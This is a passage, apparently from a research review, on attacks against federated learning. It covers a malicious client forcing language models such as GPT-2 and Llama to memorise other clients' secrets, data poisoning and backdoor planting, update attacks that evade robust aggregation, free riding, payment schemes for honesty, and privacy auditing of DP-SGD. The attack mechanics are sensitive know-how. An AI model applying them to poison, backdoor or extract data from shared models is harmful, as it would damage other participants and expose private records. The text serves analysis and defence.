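where $\alpha$ is the strength of the attacker's push. A model that had learned only the general format would spread its probability over all nine-digit numbers. The attacker makes that costly, and the remaining way to satisfy both clients is to memorise the one number that the honest client keeps confirming. Al Mamun and colleagues describe the result as a narrow valley in the error surface with high ground all round it. The random numbers do not have to lie near the secret for this to work. On average, a random nine-digit number matches the true one in fewer than one position.

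In the federated tests, ten clients fine-tuned language models together for 80 rounds under plain averaging. One client was malicious and targeted 100 secrets in the other clients' data. The table shows how many of those secrets the final model would produce with a probability above 0.5, which gives an attacker more than a 75% chance of seeing a given secret in two tries.

| Model | Federated, no attack | Federated, one malicious client | Central training, attacked |
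|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 92% | 100% |

Averaging evidently weakens the attack, but by much less than the attacker's one-tenth weight would suggest. Al Mamun and colleagues point out that the weight scales down the attacker's push. But it scales down the honest client's pull in the same way. They also found that success depends on the error at the secret relative to the error around it, not on how high the surrounding error is. If averaging shrinks the push and the pull equally, that ratio need not change much.

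The last two columns differ in the amount of training as well as in averaging. In central training the model went through the data 20 times, while the federated clients made 800 passes (ten per round for 80 rounds), so the model had far more opportunity to memorize the honest client's secret. Even without an attack, GPT-2 Medium gave 23% of the secrets a probability above 0.1 in the federated runs, compared with 15% in central training. With equal amounts of training, averaging might have weakened the attack more.

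The attack had little effect on the models' general ability. Average scores on six reasoning benchmarks fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, except for Llama-3.2-1B, which dropped from 52.8% to 49.0%. Models that read images as well as text were also vulnerable. One malicious client in ten raised the extraction rate for numbers on other clients' medical forms from 1–9% to 86–100%.

This attacker hardly needs to watch the intermediate models, because it can make its false examples in advance. Seeing the shared model is a convenience that lets it test every version for the secret without waiting for a public release. Most of the danger comes from the attacker's freedom to train its copy in the wrong direction.

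Al Mamun and colleagues also say that a variant of the attack gets past differential privacy. In this variant, the attacker ranks candidate numbers by how much the model's error rises around each, instead of asking the model for the secret. Their figures, which come from central training, support a weaker claim. The true number ranked first only when the noise was so low that the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to defeat. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it was among the top 100 candidates, but it scored below the average decoy, so the ranking gave the attacker little useful information. That much noise also ruined the model, raising its error to about seven times what it was with almost no noise.

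### Taking the model without contributing

A client can also gain by not training. Training takes computing time and exposes the client's data to attacks like those above, but the server sends every client the global model whether or not it has trained. Clients that take the model without training are called free riders, and Fraboni and co-workers analysed them in 2021. The crudest kind returns the model unchanged, so its update is zero, which any server that looks at individual updates will notice. A disguised free rider adds random noise to the copy so that it looks trained. It can choose the amount of noise based on how far the global model last moved, much as MIGO does.

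Free riding does much less harm than poisoning. In the earlier example with two parameters and five clients, the four honest clients sent (0.5, −0.25) on average. If the fifth sends zero, the model moves by (0.4, −0.2), which is the same direction but four fifths as far. If a free rider sends noise to disguise itself, the noise pushes the model a different way each time and largely cancels over many rounds. The main loss is the data that the free rider withheld, which matters most if no other client has similar data.

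### Damaging the shared model and keeping a better one

The saboteurs in earlier sections ended up with the same bad model as everyone else. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a participant that tries to get ahead of its competitors by sending harmful updates while training a separate private model.

Each malicious client keeps a copy of the global model, which it uses to prepare harmful updates, and a private model, which it trains honestly. The malicious clients average their private updates among themselves. A third model tracks only the harmful updates, to show the damage they do. Using data it has set aside, the client then fits a simple formula that combines the three models' outputs, and it trains the private model partly to imitate the combined output. Including the global model helps because it still contains knowledge from the honest clients' data, although that knowledge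 is distorted.

The main tests split the data evenly among 50 clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Min-Sum attack, which limits the total distance between a harmful update and the honest ones.

| Aggregation rule and number of attackers | Shared model, no attack | Shared model, attacked | Attackers' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 10 | 61.28% | 54.90% | 57.55% |
| Plain average, 20 | 61.28% | 38.84% | 55.99% |
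| Multi-Krum, 20 | 56.17% | 34.58% | 51.84% |
| Median, 20 | 55.25% | 29.19% | 49.02% |
| Bulyan, 20 | 59.42% | 22.18% | 53.65% |

With 20 attackers and plain averaging, the attackers' model was 17 points better than everyone else's but five points worse than the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. In all 36 of Zhang and Ye's CIFAR-10 tests of these update attacks, the attackers did worse than they would have in an honest federation with the same aggregation rule. FedThief therefore gives its users only a relative advantage. On the easier image sets, that advantage was often less than one point.

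A further test gives a rough idea of how much the attackers gained from seeing the shared model. With plain averaging and 20 attackers, the private models alone reached 50.18% accuracy. Adding the copy of the global model raised this to 52.99%, and adding the third model raised it to 55.99%. Ten attackers, who had less data of their own, gained more from the global copy, which raised their accuracy from 49.27% to 54.62%. Still, most of the attackers' accuracy came from their own pooled data. The tests did not try a single client with a fiftieth of the data, which would have much less of its own to draw on.

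### Why competitors lie, and what payments can change

Whether a company would want such a bargain depends on how much it cares about its own model and how much about its rivals'. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, treat the choice as a game. If $E_i$ is the error of client $i$'s final model and there are $N$ clients, then client $i$ receives the reward

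$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} E_j - \lambda_i E_i$$

The client gains when its rivals' errors grow and loses when its own error grows. $\lambda_i$ is the weight it gives to its own accuracy.

This formula can be applied to FedThief's results by treating the alliance as one competitor and the percentage of wrong answers as the error. Under plain averaging, the 20 attackers added 22.4 percentage points to their rivals' error and 5.3 to their own, so the attack benefited them if $\lambda$ was below about 4.2. With ten attackers, $\lambda$ had to be below about 1.7.

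Dorner and colleagues begin with a simpler task than training a network, in which the clients only want to estimate an average and there is a single round. Suppose three hospitals pool their figures for the average length of a stay. A has 4 days, B has 5 and C has 6, so the honest answer is 5. If A reports 10, the server announces 7. A knows that it added 6 and that a third of this went into the result, so it subtracts 2 and recovers the correct 5, while B and C are left with 7. This subtraction makes lying free. (In longer training it works only for the final round, because the other clients have computed their later updates from a spoiled model. That is probably one reason why FedThief's attackers fell short of the honest result.)

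The same holds for B and C. As long as a client uses the shared result at all, its rivals gain by distorting their reports further. Therefore no finite amount of lying is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no client can gain by changing only its own strategy. The outcome is better if clients are afraid to send implausible figures. For example, if ten clients can add random noise only up to the typical error of a single client's own estimate, all of them will add as much as they can. Even then, the expected squared error is 0.18 of what each would have alone, compared with 0.10 if everyone were honest.

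To make honesty pay, Dorner and colleagues propose that each client pay in proportion to the squared distance between its message $m_i$ and the average message $\bar{m}$, and that the others share the proceeds:

$$\text{payment}_i = C\lVert m_i - \bar{m}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C\lVert m_j - \bar{m}\rVert^2$$

If hospital A reports 10 in the example, the squared distances from the average of 7 are 9 for hospital A, 4 for hospital B and 1 for hospital C. Hospital A pays $6.5C$, hospital B receives $C$ and hospital C receives $5.5C$. If hospital A had reported truthfully, it would have paid $0.5C$.

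The constant $C$ has to be large enough that a lie costs more than it brings in. Suppose client $i$ adds noise with an average squared size of $\alpha^2$. The noise enters the average with weight $1/N$, so it raises each rival's squared error by $\alpha^2/N^2$, and the client's reward goes up by the same amount. Its expected payment goes up by $C\alpha^2\,((N-1)^2-1)/N^2$. Lying is a losing strategy if

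$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}$$

With ten clients, $C$ only has to exceed 1/80. With two clients, no value of $C$ is high enough, because both clients are always equally far from their average, so the payments cancel.

When everyone is honest, the expected payment is zero and the result is as accurate as under full cooperation. Clients also have reason to join if they care at least a little about their own accuracy (with ten clients, $\lambda$ must be above about 0.12). The proof assumes that the clients' data come from a common source, that each client can weigh money and accuracy on one scale, and that each expects the others to be honest. Dishonest equilibria also exist, but Dorner and colleagues think clients would find it hard to coordinate on one.

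The payments do not deter free riders and may even reward them. In the earlier example with one parameter, four honest clients sent −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If a free rider sends 0, the average is 0.08, and the free rider is closer to it than three of the four honest clients. It would receive about $0.06C$ for doing nothing. The theory covers only clients that compute an honest message and then distort it, which free riders never do.

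Where money is not an option, the server can send a noisier result to clients whose messages look suspicious. This punishes a lying client by making the result less useful to it. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in their proof while trying to have a language model translate it into a form that a computer can check. A client that ignores the shared result loses nothing when the server adds noise to it, so it can ruin everyone else's result without penalty. The corrected theorem requires every client to rely on the shared result at least to some extent, so noise can deter a competitor that wants a good model but not one that only wants to do damage.

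For training over many rounds, a similar payment scheme keeps the distortion below any level the server chooses, but under much stronger assumptions. The error function must have a single bowl-shaped minimum, and clients may only add random noise, in amounts they fix before training begins. These limits on clients exclude every state-adaptive attacker. They also exclude an attacker like PoisonedFL's that pushes in one constant direction, because random noise favours no direction.

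Simulations suggest that the payments can work for neural networks too, at least against random noise. Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters on data from about 3,600 writers, three of whom contributed at each step. A third of the writers added noise. Without payments, adding more noise earned them a higher reward, but with a large enough $C$ they did best by adding almost none. Replacing the average with the median did not remove the incentive to add noise, since the writers could do the same damage by adding more. With a penalty more than large enough to discourage noise, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006, while heavy noise raised the model's error by 0.042.

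Honest clients can still be charged under this scheme. In the hospital example, A and C each owe $0.5C$ for truthful reports because their patients differ from B's. Dorner and colleagues warn that such charges could drive away the people with unusual data whom a model most needs, and they recommend the scheme for firms but not for individuals. They also do not prove that it withstands collusion. A large enough group of colluding clients can lower its payments by moving the average towards its false reports. Attackers can be a large share of clients, as in FedThief, where 20 attackers made up two fifths of the total.

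## How much of the harm comes from watching, and how much from sending arbitrary updates?

In most attacks, the malicious client both reads the intermediate models and sends arbitrary updates, so the attack's success does not show which ability mattered. Separating their effects requires comparing four attackers, one with both abilities, one with neither, and two with only one each.

| | Supplies only data | Sends any update |
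|---|---|---|
| **Does not watch** | Mislabels its data before training and leaves them alone | Fixes its whole series of updates before training |
| **Watches** | Changes its false data after seeing each intermediate model | Changes its updates after seeing each intermediate model |

The difference between the rows is what an attacker gains by watching the model, and the difference between the columns is what they gain by sending arbitrary updates. These gains may depend on each other. Watching could help an attacker very little if they can respond only with data, but a great deal if they can send any update. Measuring all four attackers on the same model would settle this, but each available experiment covers only part of the table.

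Even the attacker in the upper left corner of the table benefits from the current model. The training program on its device computes each update from the global model it has just received, so the false data change the update more while the model still predicts other labels for them, and less once it has learned the false labels. This happens whether or not the attacker looks at the model. In the table, "watching" means choosing a contribution based on the intermediate models.

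### False data fixed in advance

Fung and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on MNIST for 3,000 rounds with ten honest clients, each of whom held the images of a single digit. Then they added one or two sybils whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. The sybils ran the ordinary training program on this fixed data, so they neither adapted their attack to the shared model nor sent arbitrary updates.

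| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| 1s that the model read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The jump between one sybil and two probably occurs because two sybils outnumber the one honest client. A classifier trained on similar images with conflicting labels tends to give each label a probability that matches its share of the labels. With one honest client and one sybil, the labels 1 and 7 are tied, so the classifier can choose either for each image. With two sybils, 7 has two thirds of the weight, and the classifier chooses it almost every time.

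So an attacker can take over a whole class without watching the model or sending arbitrary updates. The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because only one honest client held any 1s. If five had held them, the two sybils would have had two sevenths of the weight on that digit and would probably have lost. The experiment also did not include a sybil that watches the model, so it does not show how much feedback would have added. Zhao, Hu and Liu's language models were also backdoored with neither power, since the poisoned text worked without any malicious client.

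Free updates mainly reduce the number of clients an attacker needs, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found when they compared enlarged updates with data poisoning.

### Sabotage with some of the feedback removed

Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL, their attack that pushes the model in one random direction throughout training, with other attacks. In Random, a blind attack, the attacker sends random numbers multiplied by a million without using the global model. In MPAF, the attacker makes partial use of the global model, pointing each update from the current model towards a random one but not checking what earlier updates achieved. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the final model got wrong. Guessing would get 90% wrong.

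| Aggregation rule | No attack | Random | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.16 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.01 |
| Norm bound | 34.99 | 34.67 | 90.02 | 90.02 |
| Median | 34.47 | 37.43 | 61.04 | 90.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.68 | 34.78 | 67.73 | 90.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.75 | 34.98 | 34.77 | 90.00 |

If the server uses a plain average, watching adds nothing, because an attacker who sends huge random numbers ruins the model anyway. Against the four defences, the blind attacker achieved almost nothing and PoisonedFL succeeded completely. Feedback does not explain that whole difference, because random updates largely cancel one another, while PoisonedFL's fake clients all push in every round in a single direction that they chose before training began.

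Xie and colleagues come closer to an answer with ablations that replace one part of the attack at a time. In PoisonedFL, the attacker fixes the signs of an update in advance but derives the relative sizes of its entries and its overall length from the global models. One variant gave every parameter a change of the same size. On CIFAR-10 this made the attack much weaker against Multi-Krum and against FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes itself, but made little difference against other defences. The other variant always sent enormous updates, with a fixed length of 100,000. It matched the full attack against the median, the trimmed mean and the norm bound, but did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector.

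Each variant keeps one of the two feedback-driven parts, so neither is fully blind. Against the median, though, the second variant is nearly blind. A value far beyond everything the honest clients send affects the median only through its sign, and the attacker fixed the signs in advance, so its estimate of the relative sizes hardly matters. The same is true of the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values regardless of their size. Against these two rules, free updates and persistence seem to account for nearly all the damage.

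Feedback matters more when the server accepts or rejects whole updates, as Multi-Krum does. Multi-Krum never accepts an update of length 100,000, so the attacker has to find a length that it will accept. The attacker bases the length on the size of the model's last movement and lowers the multiplier $c_t$ whenever its statistical test suggests a rejection. The multiplier starts at 8, shrinks by 30% each time and never goes below 0.5. The fixed-length variant removes both adjustments, so it does not show whether the test is needed. Multi-Krum might also have accepted updates from an attacker that kept $c_t$ at 0.5 from the start and adjusted only to the size of the last movement.

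### Camouflage and feedback in backdoor attacks

The CHAMP attack in *Stealth by Conformity* raises the same problem. Its advantage over ordinary data poisoning comes from both the camouflage and the feedback that sets the camouflage's weight $\alpha_t$. The main comparison cannot separate the two because ordinary poisoning, which is equivalent to a weight fixed at zero, has neither. McGaughey and colleagues did not test an attacker with a constant weight of 0.5 or 1, which would have had camouflage without feedback.

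McGaughey and colleagues do give an indirect argument that feedback matters. On Fashion-MNIST, $\alpha_t$ varied with the aggregation rule and the trigger size. For example, it stayed high under the median but fell low under Krum with two of the three triggers. They see no obvious way for an attacker to pick these values without feedback. That is plausible if the attacker does not know the server's rule, but an attacker who knows it could rehearse the attack on its own computers and find a suitable weight beforehand.

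Other evidence suggests that the weight matters and that continuing to adjust it helps. The backdoor grew more slowly when the attacker computed $\alpha_t$ from a simple count of mislabelled trigger images and kept the rest of the attack the same. In runs with the better signal, the attacker's updates alternated between being accepted and excluded, and the attacker increased its camouflage after each exclusion. A comparison with the best constant weight for each rule would show how much these adjustments help.

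### Can fixed data do everything that adaptive updates can?

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions, false data chosen in advance can take the shared model anywhere that a watching client with free updates could take it. The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps a model $\theta_n$ of its own and the shared model $w$ ties them together. In the simplest version, training minimises

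$$\sum_n \ell_n(\theta_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert w - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

where $\ell_n$ is the error on client $n$'s data and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the models pull on one another. For given client models, the best shared model is their average.

In the earlier example, one of ten clients wants to move a parameter from 2.0 to 2.5. Suppose the other nine have so much data that their models stay at 2.0. If the attacker's model were at 7.0, the average would be $(9 \times 2.0 + 7.0)/10 = 2.5$. An attacker that can send arbitrary updates can act as if its model were at 7.0, while one that can only manipulate its data needs a dataset from which honest training would produce 7.0.

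The proof starts with free updates that bring the shared model to rest at a target. Those updates must also settle at a constant value, and a fixed false model would have the same effect on the shared model. The training program will learn that false model if it is given enough data that agree with it, so some fixed dataset can bring the shared model as close to the target as the attacker wants. Conversely, free updates that settle down can reach any target that a fixed dataset can approach this closely.

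Each step needs an assumption. The error functions must be convex (bowl-shaped), and the step size must stay constant. The attacker's updates must settle down, which excludes a client that keeps changing its aim. Any client with enough data must also end up with the model that its data support, whatever the others contribute. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this property for linear and logistic regression, but it generally fails for deep networks, where different parameter values can compute the same function. For deep networks, the theory applies only to the last layer, with all earlier layers fixed, and the attacker must be able to produce inputs with whatever internal representation the attack requires.

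The false data an attacker needs can also be impractical. In linear regression, a single false example is enough, but with $N$ clients its input has to grow in proportion to $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead use examples of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with $N^2$, reaching the order of a million with 1,000 clients. A server could rule this out by limiting how much data each client can use.

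There is a further catch that bears directly on watching. The value 7.0 depends on the other clients' data, which the attacker cannot see. Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain it by running an attack with free updates first and noting the push $g_\infty$ at which it settles. The false model is then

$$\theta = w^\dagger - \frac{g_\infty}{2\lambda}$$

where $w^\dagger$ is the target. The theorem therefore shows that suitable data exist, but their recipe for finding them relies on having watched. An attacker who has to commit itself before training needs another source of information about the honest clients.

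Their attack with free updates works by watching and correcting. The attacker assumes, as Bhagoji and colleagues' did, that the others will repeat their last combined contribution $H_{t-1}$, and it sends whatever would then land the model on the target:

$$a\,\Delta_t^m = w^\dagger - w_t - H_{t-1}$$

Suppose the model is at 2.0, the target is 2.5 and the other clients last moved the model by −0.1. The attacker contributes 0.6, which would reach the target if the others repeated their −0.1. If they contribute −0.3 instead, the model lands at 2.3. The attacker sees this and contributes 0.5 in the next round, which brings the model to 2.5 if the others repeat their −0.3. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that these corrections lead exactly to the target under the squared penalty above, if the error functions are convex and smooth and the steps are small enough. The attacker needs no honest data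 and no knowledge of the other clients beyond what it can infer from the global models.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST with ten honest clients, each with 6,000 images. The attacker tried to make the model read every digit as the next one, so that a 0 becomes a 1 and a 9 becomes a 0. The attack succeeded under the squared penalty but failed under a penalty that limits any one client's influence on the shared model. The attacker received the intermediate models in both cases, so limiting its influence was enough to stop the attack. This is one of the few tests that restrict what a watching client can send without restricting what it sees.

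Malicious clients could still do harm if they were restricted to real training on real datasets. Farhadkhani and colleagues used their theorem to show that known limits on robust aggregation also apply to data poisoning, where attackers can only choose their data. If $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, that limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

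### A ladder of privacy attackers

Privacy research separates the effect of watching from the effect of sending arbitrary updates more clearly. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave an attacker more abilities step by step and measured how much it could learn about the training data. The experiments used DP-SGD, the standard method for training a network with differential privacy, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. The theory behind DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model and can choose gradients freely, and the experiments tested how much of the leakage allowed by the privacy guarantee requires such an attacker.

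Their test is a guessing game. One program trains a model either with or without a particular record, and the attacker has to guess which. If it answers "with" in a fraction $p$ of the runs that included the record and a fraction $q$ of those that did not, the definition of differential privacy implies

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{p - \delta}{q}$$

In one test on CIFAR-10, $p$ was 1.7% and $q$ was 0.2%, which gives an estimate of about 2.1 for $\varepsilon$. Such small percentages are uncertain with only 1,000 trials, so after allowing for chance, Nasr and colleagues could establish only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.31. The theory guaranteed that it was at most 4.

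The rows below come from different datasets and privacy settings, so only the two results on Purchase, the set of shopping records, are directly comparable.

| What the attacker can do | Leakage shown (ε) | Guaranteed limit (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about an ordinary record (CIFAR-10) | 0.31 | 4 |
| Design the record, query the final model | Roughly a tenth of the limit | 1 to 10 |
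| Design the record once, see all intermediate models (Purchase) | 0.25 | 2 |
| Redesign the record at every step, see all intermediate models (Purchase) | 0.37 | 2 |
| Write a gradient directly, see all intermediate models | 0.3 | 1 |
| Write a gradient and choose all the other data as well | 3.6 | 4 |

Seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly when the attacker had to keep to one record. It measured the model's error on that record at every step, but this revealed little more than the final model's error did. The attacker gained more in the fourth row, where it could use each intermediate model to design a new false example, chosen to change the next model's answer on a test record as much as possible. Nasr and colleagues called this ability "the missing key" to exploiting the intermediate models. It raised the leakage on Purchase from 0.25 to 0.37. Since the odds of a correct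 guess grow with $e^\varepsilon$, the factor rises from 1.28 to 1.45, which is still modest.

Direct control of the gradient was more powerful. The attacker watches the first steps, picks parameters that hardly move, and then pushes half of them up and half down. Later it checks whether the two halves have drifted apart. The last row adds an artificial dataset on which the honest examples produce no gradient, and a step size of zero, so that nothing disturbs the attacker's changes.

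This ladder describes a federated attacker only indirectly. On every rung but the first, the attacker designs the record or gradient it then tries to detect. A client that wants to know about someone else's patient file cannot design that file. The upper rungs therefore measure the most that could leak about anyone, and a real client's success against honest data may be far lower. The ladder also has no attacker who writes gradients without seeing the intermediate models.

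### What happens when the intermediate models are hidden

Two later studies filled that gap. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) let the attacker choose its gradients, but only before training, and showed it only the final model. The attacker put the largest permitted gradient on a single parameter and measured how far that parameter had moved by the end of training. When it inserted this gradient at every step of CIFAR-10 training, the leakage reached the maximum the theory allows, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection.

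A short calculation explains why. Suppose each step moves the parameter by 1 if the attacker's gradient is present, and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $T$ steps the pushes add up to $T$, while the noise grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, so the final model gives a ratio of signal to noise of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

Someone who watched would get $T$ separate readings with a ratio of $1/\sigma$ each, and these combine to the same $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. The final model already contains the sum, and the sum is all the attacker needs. (The honest examples' gradients hardly matter in a network with many parameters, since they spread their limited length over all of them. In a network with only 68 parameters, the attacker had to simulate the training first to find a quiet one.)

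Watching helps if the gradient appears only at every $k$th step, because noise still arrives at every step. A watching attacker can ignore the steps in between, but the final model includes the noise from all of them, which divides the ratio by $\sqrt{k}$. In Cebere and colleagues' experiments, $\sigma$ was 4 and the attacker's gradient appeared 250 times. By this simple calculation, a watching attacker would guess correctly about 98% of the time. An attacker who saw only the final model would do so about 98% of the time for $k = 1$, 81% for $k = 5$ and 65% for $k = 25$. In the experiments, leakage also fell further below the limit as $k$ grew.

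For convex problems, theory shows that if a record is used only in the first step, what the final model reveals about it shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. This is because a bowl-shaped error function never drives two slightly different models further apart, and the noise gradually masks any remaining difference. A neural network's error function can have ridges, so a small early push may decide which valley the model ends up in. Cebere and colleagues constructed an artificial function of this kind, on which all later honest gradients reinforce the attacker's first push. Hiding the intermediate models then gave no protection with large batches and little noise. It helped with small batches and more noise, but the leakage levelled off above zero. They think an attacker is unlikely to be able to create such extreme conditions with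 a real dataset.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, found a larger benefit from hiding the intermediate models. They trained 1,024 CIFAR-10 models, half of them with the attacker's contribution, and again showed the attacker only the final version. When the other training data were real, an attacker who wrote gradients directly learned less than one who mislabelled an image, which reverses the order of Nasr and colleagues' ladder. Steinke and colleagues explain that the gradient attacks relied heavily on the intermediate models, while an attacker with a mislabelled image only has to check the final model's error on it. This suggests that sending arbitrary updates helps an attacker much less when they cannot see the intermediate models.

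Cebere and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because their prearranged gradients beat mislabelled images by a wide margin even at $k = 25$. Their attacker knew exactly which steps contained its gradient, whereas Steinke and colleagues drew batches at random and told the attacker only how often to expect its contribution. The training methods also differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

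Steinke and colleagues also offer a rough formula for the leakage from the final model alone, which treats the error function as a straight line. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on conversations, the standard analysis gave $\varepsilon = 8$ for an attacker who sees everything, and the formula gave 6.0 for one who sees only the final model. The formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee, and they constructed artificial cases in which the leakage exceeds it, including one where the final model encodes the whole training history.

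If rounds of federated training behave like the steps in these audits, how much an attacker gains by watching depends on how often the victim takes part. A hospital that joins every round adds to its trace each time, and in the worst case someone with only the final model can read that trace as well as a client who saw every version. A phone that takes part once leaves a trace in only one round, and noise from later rounds obscures it, so whether another client was watching at the time matters more for the phone's owner.

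## How far does the danger hold in deployed systems?

A client can adapt its attack to the shared model only if it takes part more than once, because it needs one round to send an update and a later one to see its effect on the model. A hospital that trains with nine others normally joins every round, while a phone among millions may never take part a second time.

If the server draws $n$ of $N$ clients at random in each of $T$ rounds, a client takes part

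$$\frac{nT}{N}$$

times on average. Suppose ten million phones are available and the server draws 1,000 of them in each of 2,000 rounds. The average phone then takes part 0.2 times. About 18% of the phones take part at all, and fewer than 2% do so twice or more. These figures depend heavily on the system. With one million phones, 5,000 per round and 10,000 rounds, each phone would take part about 50 times. An attacker can also keep its phone plugged in and online, which probably gets it more turns than the average owner.

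An attacker with $M$ phones receives the current model whenever the server draws at least one of them. In any given round, the probability of this is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^n$$

The table applies this to the same 2,000 rounds and adds a hospital for comparison.

| Attacker | Rounds in which it sees the model | Average share of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten million phones | 0.2 | 0.00001% |
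| 1,000 of ten million phones | about 190 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 of ten million phones | about 1,260 | 0.1% |
| One of ten hospitals | 2,000 | 10% |

The attacker's 1,000 phones see a new version about every ten rounds, which is often enough to follow the training, but they send only one update in 10,000. If the server drew 5,000 phones per round, the attacker would see the model in 39% of rounds but have no more influence, because its share of the updates would still be $M/N$. An attacker on phones can therefore watch the model fairly easily but has little weight in the average.

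### Two calculations about random selection

Chen and colleagues, who compared the fourteen platforms, argue that researchers studying poisoning overestimate attackers by assuming they can take part whenever they choose. They support this with two calculations about a system in which the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round.

In the first case, the server samples ten of 100 clients each round. To have at least four malicious clients in the sample with 99% probability, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100. That figure treats the ten draws as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. If it picks ten different clients, 69 are enough. This correction matters much less than the requirement of four malicious clients in nearly every round, which few attacks need.

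| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |

An attacker with 20 clients would get four or more of them into about 110 of 1,000 rounds, and could wait for those rounds. Li and colleagues' learned policy did its lasting damage in roughly this way, after the server happened to draw five malicious clients at once. With 20 malicious clients in 100, that should happen about once in 40 rounds. Other attacks need less luck. A3FL, for example, planted its backdoor with a single malicious client among 100.

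The second calculation puts the chance that the server draws a given client five rounds in a row at $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. This is correct for one client and five rounds named in advance. But a run of five could begin at almost any point in training, and a client has about a 1.8% chance of at least one such run over 2,000 rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has a $0.67^5$, or 13%, chance that the server draws at least one of them in each of five given rounds.

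Attackers rarely need to take part in consecutive rounds. A client that the server picks a tenth of the time takes part in about 200 of 2,000 rounds, and Neves's lone client needed only about 15 to plant its backdoors. Gaps between rounds make the client's subtraction less exact, but it can still test each model it receives. For a single phone, however, one in 100,000 greatly overstates the chance of being picked for five consecutive rounds. In the example with ten million phones, that chance is one in $10^{20}$.

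Chen and colleagues are right to object to experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round, but their calculations don't show that random selection stops an attacker who can wait.

### Backdoors under less tidy conditions

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks with their TFLlib software, on models trained on images, text, and tables of shopping and hospital records. Between one and ten of the 100 clients were malicious. The server drew ten clients per round and used plain averaging without a defence. The attackers tried to plant backdoors with six published methods, including model replacement, Neurotoxin and A3FL, but only four of the six could be applied to the text and tables.

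In the ideal setting, clients had similar data, equal hardware and reliable connections. In the practical setting, their data differed, slower devices trained less, and some updates never reached the server. Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training so that one lucky final round would not skew the result.

Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere in the ideal setting. In the practical setting, the outcome depended on the attack and the dataset:

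- On the hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase, which uses rare inputs that honest clients hardly ever hold, stayed effective. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and an attack that splits the trigger between several clients did much worse.
- On the shopping records, the split-trigger attack succeeded at one particular number of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so its owner would have noticed.
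- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still worked well.

Adding malicious clients did not reliably help, and many attacks that scored well on average swung widely from round to round.

Chen and colleagues partly blame random selection for this instability, but their set-up doesn't support that. By their description, the server drew ten of the 100 clients at random in both settings, and only the data, devices and connections differed. Ignoring dropouts, each client could also expect to be selected 50 to 200 times, depending on the dataset, which is closer to how often a hospital would take part than a phone. Chen and colleagues also barred attackers from enlarging their updates, which is the central step in model replacement, so that attack's poor results are unsurprising. TFLlib includes attacks that try to ruin a model, but the paper gives no results for them.

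In deployed systems, the server closes each round after a fixed time and ignores late updates, so a client that spends extra computing time adapting its attack to the shared model may miss the deadline. Attackers who retrain a trigger or a hostile copy of the model every round would need fast devices, and a hijacked phone may not be fast enough.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier, mainly by asking what an attack would require. Experiments at the time often assumed that a quarter of the clients were malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach that share.

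An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their software, rent access to phones that criminals have already hijacked, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code working as the training software changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team able to do this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably take over the server too.

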